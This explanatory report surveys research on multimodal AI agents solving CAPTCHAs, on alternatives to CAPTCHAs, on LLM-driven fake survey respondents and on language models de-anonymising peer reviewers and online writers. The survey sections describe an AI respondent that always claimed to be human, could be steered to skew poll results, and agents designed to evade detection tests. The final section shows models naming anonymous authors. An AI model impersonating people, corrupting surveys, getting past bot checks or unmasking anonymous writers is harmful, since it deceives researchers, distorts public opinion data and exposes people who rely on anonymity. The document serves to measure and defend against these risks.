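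Each program in that comparison was built for a particular kind of CAPTCHA, so websites could still hope to defend themselves by inventing new kinds of puzzles. Someone would have to build a new program for each one, and the site could then change the puzzle again.

### General-purpose models since 2025

Multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images, threaten that strategy because they can read the instructions for an unfamiliar puzzle. Researchers usually test them as agents that look at a web page and then click, drag and type.

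*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) tested people and agents on 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li et al., December 2025) tested seven models on 18 of those types. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., June 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzles, first on clean web pages and then under harder conditions. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan et al., September 2026) tested two people and three widely used commercial models, among others, on 4,000 new puzzles of the 20 types in *Open CaptchaWorld*.

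| Test | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld*, 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% (OpenAI o3) |
| *COGNITION*, December 2025 | not measured | 59.4% (GPT-5) |
| *HLL*, June 2026, clean pages | not measured | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *HLL*, harder puzzles | not measured | 62% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *HLL*, solving process also checked | not measured | 45.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
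| *CaptchaArena*, September 2026 | 94.1% | 69.2% |

On the 20 CAPTCHA types that appear in both the first and the last test, the best model score rose from 40% to 69%, while the human score barely changed. The two tests used different puzzles and gave the models different ways to control the page, so the scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so even the latest scores probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

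In Wang and colleagues' tests, the seven models averaged 42.3% at the first try, but success varied widely by puzzle type. Models usually succeeded at picking out animals or following a path, but mostly scored below 20% on six types: adding up dice, placing a dot, clicking icons in order, picking an area, selecting patches of an image and matching rotations. The dataset had only a few hundred puzzles, typically fewer than 20 per type, so a model that scored zero on one type could easily have a true success rate of 10%.

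An average across CAPTCHA types is also a poor guide to the CAPTCHAs that visitors meet. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites and weighted each type by how often someone browsing the web would encounter it. Tests of off-the-shelf models do not measure what the most determined attackers could do, so *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied models specialised for each type of puzzle.

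Song and colleagues' last condition, the most interesting for defenders, counted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it were consistent with solving the puzzle. On the eight families that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0% and ranked first under this condition. The study does not report how many people would have failed the same check, so it doesn't show whether a website could use it without rejecting too many human users.

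### Why pointing, counting and ordering last longer

Recognition tasks don't require much precision. To pick the photographs with a bus in them, a model needs only a rough idea of what each photograph shows, and it chooses from a short list. To put a dot at the end of a particular line, it has to choose from every point on the image, and only a small area is correct. Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that models often described the correct place but then gave a point just outside the accepted area.

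Counting and ordering also combine many small judgements into one answer, so a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong. If a model has a 90% chance of finding each of five icons, it finds all five only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and it still has to click them in the right order. Kelly and colleagues found that 173 of 303 wrong counting answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. A CAPTCHA rejects such answers even though they are nearly right.

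Longer reasoning doesn't help models much with pictures, either. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and rule-following but only three on pictures. If a model has misjudged where something is, further reasoning builds on that mistake. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account in which one of Anthropic's most powerful models tried to find the odd shape out in a set, but kept re-examining the images and questioning its conclusions until the challenge expired.

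Models can also report likely text instead of what is in the picture. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed four models a speech bubble containing a misspelled word. On every attempt, all four answered with the word that would normally appear there. Predicting likely text, which makes language models good at guessing secrets, made them worse at copying unlikely text.

### How far the gap has closed

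By November 2026 the gap between people and models on easy questions had nearly closed. The final version of Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions, and the five best models answered 96–98% of them correctly on a single try. Individual people averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions from which the researchers wrote the rest. That average overstates how well people do, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved.

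The models were less dependable than these scores suggest. A model counted as reliable on a question only if it answered that question and three close variants correctly on four tries each, and the top five models were reliable on an average of 85.8% of the questions. These failures hardly protect a website, since an attacker can easily tolerate failing one time in 25, though they are a serious problem for a business that wants to hand work to a model.

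Su and colleagues reported much worse results for the models after removing the questions that models had already mastered. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries and 27.5% of the counting questions. Because of the removal, these figures show where models still fail but not how often. Some of the questions would also make poor CAPTCHAs, such as one whose answer was 106 rings.

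The two exams show that models can now recognize most of what a person sees, but neither involved clicking or dragging. A model that finds the right answer may still fail a puzzle because it cannot put the pointer in the right place.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new design that has held up well. The visitor watches a three-second video of moving dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but people see a word, a rotating object or a walking figure when the video plays. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent, tested with models from early 2026, managed 16.8%, about the same as random choice (16.7%). Zhang and colleagues present this as a gap in current agents and do not claim it will last.

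### What extra tries are worth

Most sites let a visitor who fails try again. If a program passes each time with probability p, and the tries are independent, it fails three in a row with probability (1 − p)³. Its chance of passing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)³.

For p = 0.4, this is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A 60% first-try rate becomes 94%, and a 10% rate becomes 27%.

Real tries are not fully independent. Suppose a model always solves 40% of puzzle types and never solves the others. If the site repeats the failed type, the pass rate is still 40% after three tries. If it picks a new type at random each time, the rate rises to 78%. A site that changes puzzles to help people therefore also helps programs.

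With six options and three tries, a program that guesses at random passes 42% of the time, so even the moving dots would be a weak test in that form. One such question is worth log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, by the measure used for passwords. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce a guesser's chance to one in 216, while 98.8% of people would still pass at the measured human success rate.

### The price of a human solver

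People have sold CAPTCHA solutions for as long as CAPTCHAs have been common. By 2010 they sold for as little as one dollar per thousand, according to Porcelli. At that price, someone who solved one every ten seconds would bring in 36 cents an hour. In 2026 Ousat and colleagues found seven services, most of them mixing people and software, with listed prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand, or 0.01 to 0.5 US cents each. Wang and colleagues give a higher range of 0.5 to 2 cents each.

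At Ousat and colleagues' prices, a million fake accounts would cost an attacker between $100 and $5,000 in CAPTCHAs. Whether that deters the attacker depends on what each account is worth. A spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per comment would lose money, while a thief testing stolen bank passwords would hardly notice the cost. CAPTCHAs have always made automation more expensive but have never kept out attackers willing to pay, which is why Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the premise of the test economic and not cryptographic.

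The price of human solvers also limits what a better puzzle can achieve. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues estimated that a leading model could solve the easier types for less than 10 cents each, and that the hard types cost ten to a hundred times more. Paid solvers were probably cheaper than the model even on some of the easy types. A puzzle that no model can solve would therefore raise an attacker's costs only to what people charge to solve it. Nearly everyone, including paid solvers, finds the moving dots easy.

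So far, language models have had less effect on the price of solving CAPTCHAs than on who can get past one without planning to. An ordinary browsing assistant may now solve one while doing a task for its user, without a solving service.

### Who gets shut out

CAPTCHAs burden some legitimate visitors much more than others. If 93.3% of people pass on the first try, as in Luo and colleagues' test, 67,000 of every million visitors fail at least once. In 2010, Elie Bursztein and colleagues collected answers to more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs and found that non-native English speakers were slower, and were less accurate on the types that relied on English.

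Blind people cannot solve visual CAPTCHAs. The usual alternative is a recording of distorted speech, which Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested in 2009 with more than 150 blind and sighted participants. The audio CAPTCHAs were clearly harder and slower for both groups than visual ones. They also weaken a site's security, because ordinary speech recognition software has defeated them, and adding noise would make them harder for the people who depend on them.

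The newer puzzles worsen the conflict between security and accessibility. They require precise pointing, dragging or watching moving dots, which are still difficult for models but are also difficult or impossible for people with poor sight or unsteady hands. Plain-language questions were the most accessible kind of CAPTCHA and are now among the easiest for programs to solve.

Scoring spares most visitors any task but penalises those who reveal little about themselves. People who use a private window, a VPN (which hides their network address) or strict privacy settings run into block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs, according to *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), a technical post from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

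### Vouching for the device

One replacement is device attestation, in which a phone or computer uses its hardware to prove to a website that it is genuine and runs approved software. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. Once Apple has vouched for the device, an issuer gives it a limited batch of one-time tokens, and the browser uses one in place of a CAPTCHA. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so the site can check the signature but cannot link one visit to another.

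Mozilla accepts that the tokens protect privacy and that limiting their number works, but it objects that the manufacturer has to keep control of a device after selling it. If many sites required attestation, access to the web would depend on owning expensive hardware from a few companies. Google's proposal, Web Environment Integrity, would also have let sites see which browser a visitor was using. Sites could then have accepted only approved browsers, making it nearly impossible to launch a new one. Google abandoned the plan in 2023.

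Attestation also does not do what a CAPTCHA was meant to do. As Porcelli points out, it shows that a device is genuine, not that a person is using it.

### Vouching for the person

Proof of personhood aims to show that a real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who, and to prevent that person from being counted more than once. The largest project is World, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, co-founded. It scans a person's irises with a special device and issues a credential that works differently on each site, so that sites cannot match their records of the same person. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people.

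The main objections to World's iris scanning are that people cannot change their irises and that one private operator runs the enrolment. Kenya suspended the scanning in 2023, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there. Steven Adler and colleagues have proposed a more general scheme in which trusted issuers would each give a person only one personhood credential. Porcelli notes that nobody has deployed such a scheme.

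Porcelli's own proposal uses the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer its residents. The person shows their state identity credential once, to a registered issuer, and gets a fixed number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. The state has already ensured that each person enrols only once, which is the hard part. But people without a wallet could not take part, and the limit on tokens per person depends on a wallet feature that does not yet exist.

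Like CAPTCHAs, these schemes are vulnerable to people who sell their help. Some participants in Idena, an earlier project that verified people through simultaneous tests, rented out their accounts. A limit on tokens per person restricts how many each seller can supply. Porcelli's design deliberately lets a person hand tokens to a program, so a valid token shows that somebody has vouched for the visit but doesn't show that anyone is reading the page.

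### Limiting how much each visitor can do

A third approach limits how much each visitor can do instead of checking whether the visitor is human. Mozilla argues that this is enough because bots do harm by acting on a scale no person could. Cloudflare, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge back its proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026).

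PACT relies on something that would be hard to acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. The organisation that provides it, called an Anchor, gives the user's browser anonymous endorsements. At a new site, the browser exchanges one for a credential with a hidden counter. The site can raise the counter for good behaviour and lower it for bad, but it learns only whether the visitor is still within the limit. An AI assistant could carry its user's credential and share the same limit.

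Porcelli objects that an Anchor costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user. Mozilla cites the same fact as a reason the scheme would work, since an attacker needs thousands of Anchors and a user needs one. Who is right depends on how many actions the limits allow. If a five-dollar subscription allows a thousand actions, each costs half a cent, which is about the highest price of a paid CAPTCHA solution. If it allows a hundred thousand, each costs much less than most paid CAPTCHA solutions.

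The design also has unsolved problems. To protect privacy, it hides which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so a site cannot give more initial trust to visitors with stronger backing. The site has to set everyone's first allowance to suit the weakest Anchor it accepts, and it will have trouble noticing an Anchor that vouches for anybody who asks. Mozilla suggests collecting encrypted statistics about each Anchor to catch this. Visitors with no endorsement would still need another way in, and one option Mozilla lists is a CAPTCHA.

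## Written answers and attention checks in online surveys

Opinion surveys use CAPTCHAs, but survey firms also screen respondents by their answers. Someone who contradicts an earlier answer or types nonsense into a text box is probably a bot, or a person clicking through for the money. For two decades researchers followed the rule that "careful, coherent responding is good data", in the words of *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026).

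The rule matters most in opt-in surveys, which anyone can take in return for a small payment. Researchers recruit participants through services such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

### What the checks catch

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. A consistency check compares answers that should agree. An open-ended question asks for a sentence or two in the respondent's own words. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that open-ended questions had been the best practice because bots could easily click on multiple-choice answers, but researchers expected to be able to identify bots by their written answers.

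Attention checks catch careless people. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 11,114 adults from an opt-in source and asked four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%.

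### Machine-written public comments in 2019

Public comments on government rules provided the first good evidence that coherent writing no longer indicated a human writer. US agencies must consider the relevant comments they receive on a proposed rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and more than 21 million came from programs that swapped synonyms into a template. Researchers could identify these comments afterwards because their sentences shared the same structure.

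*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) tested whether a language model could avoid that giveaway. Over four days in October 2019, a program using the smallest version of GPT-2 submitted 1,001 comments to a federal website about Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These made up 55.3% of the comments the site received, and Weiss then withdrew them.

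Weiss also asked 108 people on MTurk to sort comments into human-written and machine-written. They had first passed a test on easier examples, and each saw 26 comments, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

The judges were online workers rather than agency staff, who read far more comments and might notice patterns across them. A comment is also easier to fake than a survey response because the writer doesn't have to answer follow-up questions.

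### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Six years later, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested a program on whole questionnaires in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), which won a 2025 prize from the journal that published it, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The program ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and answered each time as a different invented American.

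Westwood gave an AI survey respondent 20 attention checks from the academic literature, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials, and all ten errors were on two of the checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. When asked whether it was a person or a language model, it always answered that it was a person.

Its answers were also consistent with one another. Average reported rent rose from $591 a month for the lowest income group to $2,154 for the highest. An invented 88-year-old reported three children but no time spent at children's sports events. Open-ended answers varied with the invented person's education, and invented people with the least schooling misspelled words more than three times as often as invented college graduates.

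Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a model and hard for nearly all people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of them. It was less convincing on geography, where it named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, far more than a typical sample of Americans would.

Trap questions can even increase such programs' share of a sample. If 50 of 1,000 respondents are programs that never fail these questions, and the questions remove 180 careless people, the programs' share rises from 5% to 6.1%.

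### How few answers can flip a poll

A few false answers can reverse the result of a close poll. If one candidate leads by d respondents, d + 1 extra answers for the other candidate reverse the order. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 false answers are enough.

Westwood applied this reasoning to seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 synthetic respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. At his estimate of five cents per completed survey, 52 responses would cost $2.60.

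Fifty-two people paid to lie would affect a poll as much as 52 answers from the model, but the model makes false answers cheaper and harder to spot afterwards. When Westwood instructed the program to favour one party, the Republican share in a question about the 2028 election went from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on the party, while the invented people's stated party membership barely moved. Polls are much harder to flip when one side leads by several points or when people can join only by invitation. Westwood notes that an attacker would also need accounts on the panel and would have to be selected for the survey.

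Programs with no political instructions can distort results too. Westwood repeated a known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. The program guessed the researchers' hypothesis in 84.7% of trials, and its answers showed an effect about 22 percentage points larger than in the original study. Careless people add random noise, which tends to hide real effects, but these answers would make a weak or absent effect look strong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents pollsters deliberately use in place of people also distort results, by exaggerating differences between demographic groups.

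### What the study did not test

To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of its answers without entering them into a live survey page, so the 99.8% describes the content of the answers. He also showed the program completing a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. He did not recruit people to take the same survey for comparison, and he wrote that he did not believe such programs dominated survey panels.

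Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has mixed up three things: people who use a model to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when given the link, and programs that take part in a panel as members without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. Companies such as Prolific keep long-term records of each member's identity, devices and behaviour, so a program that passes one questionnaire would still need to build a believable account.

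PNAS rejected the reply, and of its five authors, one works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. The distinction they draw is still sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates the answers but not the scripts that submit them. However, an outsider would need those scripts to test whether the program could work on a real panel.

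### How common machine respondents are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, so that researchers could see they were human. Five tests flagged many agents and almost no people. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of those five tests.

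| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

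Some of these failures are honest people. If a share h of people fail and every agent does, an observed failure rate f implies that the share of agents is

(f − h) / (1 − h).

With h at 2.4%, the estimated share of agents is 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk. Prolific's result was not statistically different from that of the people tested in person. The formula assumes that people behave the same way at home as they do in front of a researcher. At home they can paste text or look things up, which the tests may flag, so the true share of agents is probably lower.

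*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It reports agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged MTurk responses seemed to come from old-fashioned scripts. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon says these responses showed low consistency and comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

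Prolific paid for that study and built its detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to take part, told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company could check it. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than most. Still, MTurk ranked as by far the worst platform in both studies, and in July 2026 Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers.

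People who use a model to help with their answers are a separate and apparently larger group. In a pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of Prolific respondents said they did not use AI in their work on the platform, and the rest said they used it for small changes of wording. In an earlier survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI on open-ended questions. Both figures are self-reported, and respondents may lose pay if they admit to using AI.

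It is harder to judge whether suspicious data came from a person without a group of known humans for comparison. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, reported that several of 39 participants in a reaction-time experiment had suspiciously regular timings. The researchers compared these timings only with simulated data, so some of the suspicious participants may have been unusual people.

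### Tests that still work

The five tests that worked in Zhang and colleagues' study looked at how respondents typed, whether they could do things most people can't, whether they obeyed instructions that were invisible to human readers (two tests), and how reCAPTCHA v3 scored them. None of these tests depended on the agents being less able than people. Two other kinds of question did not work, because agents passed some of them as easily as people did and more than 16% of the verified people failed others. Without the in-person group, a researcher could have mistaken those people for bots.

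Together the five tests caught every commercial agent working with simple instructions. Independent experts who had not seen the survey designed six agents to avoid detection, and these also failed every time. One other agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught, though the designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn one dollar.

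Fifty-two such responses would cost about $324, which should put off anyone who wants the survey payment, but not someone who wants to change a result. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, add that the cost of running agents has been falling fast, and that operators can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, which is awkward in a field where methods are expected to be public and repeatable.

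Examining the text alone has become a much less useful way to detect machine-written survey answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors of machine-written text easily caught naive use of a model, but did little better than chance against agents that imitated one respondent throughout a survey. These agents left traces in their behaviour across the questionnaire. Any single trace could be hidden, but combining several raised the average chance of ranking a machine response as more suspicious than a human one by 14 percentage points over the best existing detector.

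### Panels that nobody can join

Some pollsters avoid the problem by choosing the respondents themselves. Pew Research Center recruits its regular panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer or register twice. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice-president of methods, writes that five false accounts that each took 200 one-dollar opt-in surveys a day could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so letting a chatbot answer would earn at most $22 a month.

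A member of a panel recruited by post could still paste in a chatbot's answers, but that person would affect only one response. Recruiting by post is expensive because it takes time and labour, and many academic studies moved online because they couldn't afford it.

### When only identity is left

Checking respondents' identities is cheaper than recruiting by post, but it made the data worse in Mercer's test at Pew. Pew asked its opt-in respondents for a name and address to match against a national file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed, and Pew could match 73% of those. Keeping only the matched respondents raised the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 12%. Among the people who had refused to give their details, the share was 3%. The check had removed careful respondents who guarded their privacy and kept some careless ones whose details matched a real voter, possibly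 somebody else.

Written answers used to show whether a respondent had read the question, understood it and cared about the answer, whereas an identity check shows only that the person exists. Westwood points out that even a face or document check at the start of a survey cannot guarantee that the same person completes it. Such a check also cannot distinguish a respondent who asks a model to correct their grammar from one who asks it for an opinion. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between platforms were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance, and verifying identity does little to reduce those differences.

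Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry to be the most likely to refuse biometric checks. Online recruitment had been especially valuable for reaching these people. Westwood warns that harder questions could filter out people with less schooling and non-native speakers.

Public agencies face the same choice. Planning Magazine reported in June 2026 that the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a California regulator, had become suspicious of a batch of emailed comments and contacted a small group of the senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent anything. The agency did not establish whether a model had written the comments, but it is considering a system that would require commenters to verify that they are human. US agencies often let people comment anonymously, which such a system would prevent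 unless it hid the commenter's name.

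## Anonymous writing and the analysis of style

An unsigned comment, review or letter still shows how its author writes. Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of style, such as how often they use particular small words. Anonymous writers have always run some risk of being recognised, but for a long time mainly by people who already knew their writing well.

### Counting small words

Stylometry usually starts with function words, such as "of", "but" and "upon". Writers need them whatever the subject and rarely think about how often they use them. To build a profile of each candidate author, an analyst measures how large a share of their signed writing these words make up, along with habits such as punctuation and sentence length. The analyst then measures the same features in the unsigned text and picks the candidate whose profile fits best.

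The classic example is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how the two men used common words.

Suppose that a writer uses a word r times per thousand words. In a simple model, the probability that a text of n thousand words contains the word exactly k times is

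(rn)ᵏ e⁻ʳⁿ / k!

Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about 0.2 times. The probability that a 2,000-word essay contains no "upon" is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, at Hamilton's rate and e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, at Madison's. If the two men were equally likely authors beforehand, the absence of "upon" makes Madison about 270 times as likely as Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence from many words, using a more careful model because words tend to cluster, and attributed all twelve essays to Madison. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) reports that most other studies have agreed.

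Stylometry also helped identify J. K. Rowling as the author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a 2013 crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. After an anonymous tip, *The Sunday Times* asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, to compare the book with a novel by Rowling and novels by three other British crime writers. Juola measured word lengths, the most common words, and short sequences of letters and words. Rowling was the only candidate who remained plausible on every measure, and she confirmed she had written the book.

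In both cases, the analysts had a short list of suspects and whole essays or novels to compare. Without the tip, Juola would have had no reason to include Rowling, and his method would still have ranked one of the other three authors as the closest match.

### A hundred thousand blogs

Most writing habits reveal much less than Hamilton's use of "upon". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, estimated in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that the proportions in which a person uses "since" and "because" typically give less than one bit of information. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A program therefore needs at least 17 such habits, and considerably more because the information they give overlaps.

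*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested whether writing style could identify an anonymous author among 100,000 blogs. Earlier work that relied on style alone had distinguished about 300 authors. The researchers reduced each blog post to about 1,200 measurements. They removed signatures and counted only words that reveal little about the topic, so that the program could not match one cooking blog with another by subject. Then they treated a few posts from one blog, typically three, as anonymous and had the program rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources.

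The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 for a random guess. The right blog was among its first 20 guesses 35% of the time. When the program had 40 to 50 signed posts by the author, twice the average, its first guess was right 30–35% of the time.

Narayanan and colleagues also let the program decline to answer when it was unsure. This raised its precision, the share of its answers that were right, from 20% to over 80%, but halved its recall, the share of all authors it correctly identified, to 10%. At 80% precision, the program would have named 12,500 of the 100,000 authors, 10,000 correctly and 2,500 wrongly.

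The program did worse when the anonymous and signed texts came from different settings. Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a Google profile, and used one blog in each pair to search for the other. The program's first guess was right about 12% of the time. Letting it abstain raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall.

Narayanan and colleagues concluded that writing style could expose an anonymous blogger or whistleblower who did not disguise it. The most likely use was to produce a shortlist that an investigator could narrow down with other clues, such as where the author lived or when they logged in. A whistleblower's employer can start with its own staff as the shortlist. Brennan and colleagues describe a company with about 100 employees that can collect thousands of words of each person's writing from emails and reports.

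### Linking anonymous reviews

Academic peer review is one of the largest systems that depend on anonymous writing. In double-blind review, reviewers are not told who wrote a paper, and its authors are not told who reviewed it. The reviewers' anonymity protects those who criticise powerful colleagues. During reviewing for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, a software flaw exposed the identities of people connected with more than 10,000 submissions, and reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery followed, according to *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026).

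Many conferences publish their anonymous reviews, which gives an attacker a large collection to compare. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Zhang and Zhang collected 147,367 reviews from ICLR 2023 to 2025 and tested whether a language model that compared texts in small groups could start from one review and find others by the same person. Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, so nine volunteers supplied 25 of their own and checked the results.

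They ran the same kind of search on blog posts by 1,500 people and emails by 174 Enron employees. The last column below shows how often a random list of 20 would include a text by the right author.

| Collection | Texts searched | Match in first 5 | Match in first 20 | Random list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | 27,095–75,501 per year | 28% | 44% | 0.13% |
| Enron emails | 8,700 | 74% | 88% | about 11% |
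| Blog posts | 15,000 | 74% | 94% | about 1% |

The result for reviews, 11 successes in 25 tries, is far above chance but imprecise. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. A match links one anonymous review to another without naming the reviewer. But if a reviewer has ever revealed that they wrote one review, matches to it reveal that they wrote the others too.

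The emails and blogs were easier partly because each author had many more texts in the collection. The model also received the full text, including greetings, sign-offs and favourite subjects, which Narayanan and colleagues had deliberately excluded from their measurements. Zhang and Zhang used a model from early 2025, so a current one would probably do better.

Wang and Luo tested whether an anonymous peer review can be matched to the reviewer's own paper, which would help identify the reviewer. Many conferences require authors to review other people's submissions, so a reviewer's own paper is often among the submissions to the same conference. The test used 298 signed reviews from an open publishing platform, with names and other direct clues removed. For each review, a program searched a median of 414 papers from the same research area. It ranked the reviewer's own paper first 34.6% of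 the time and in the top ten 63.4% of the time. When a stronger language model did the final ranking, the reviewer's own paper came first 56.4% of the time. That paper was always in the pool, which would not be true for a reviewer who had submitted nothing.

A paper's authors can be identified too. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to choose the author from five researchers who worked on similar problems. The model was correct 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers were correct 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from random choice, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage over people.

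### Naming an author without a list

All of these tests gave the program a set of texts or names to choose from. By late 2026 the strongest language models could often identify an author without one. Their training data includes so much of the web that they may have already learned how a particular person writes.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without giving them a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, another major AI conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped run the conference and did this part of the work alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

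Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Other models ranged from 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Success depended heavily on how much the person had already published. Desai and colleagues also tested short stories, novel excerpts, and comments on the discussion site Reddit, where the answer was a username. All of these texts were new.

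| Writer | Share of texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with over 500 posts in that forum in the past year | 69% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with none | 2% |
| Fiction author with over 10,000 reader ratings on Goodreads | 100% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction author with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

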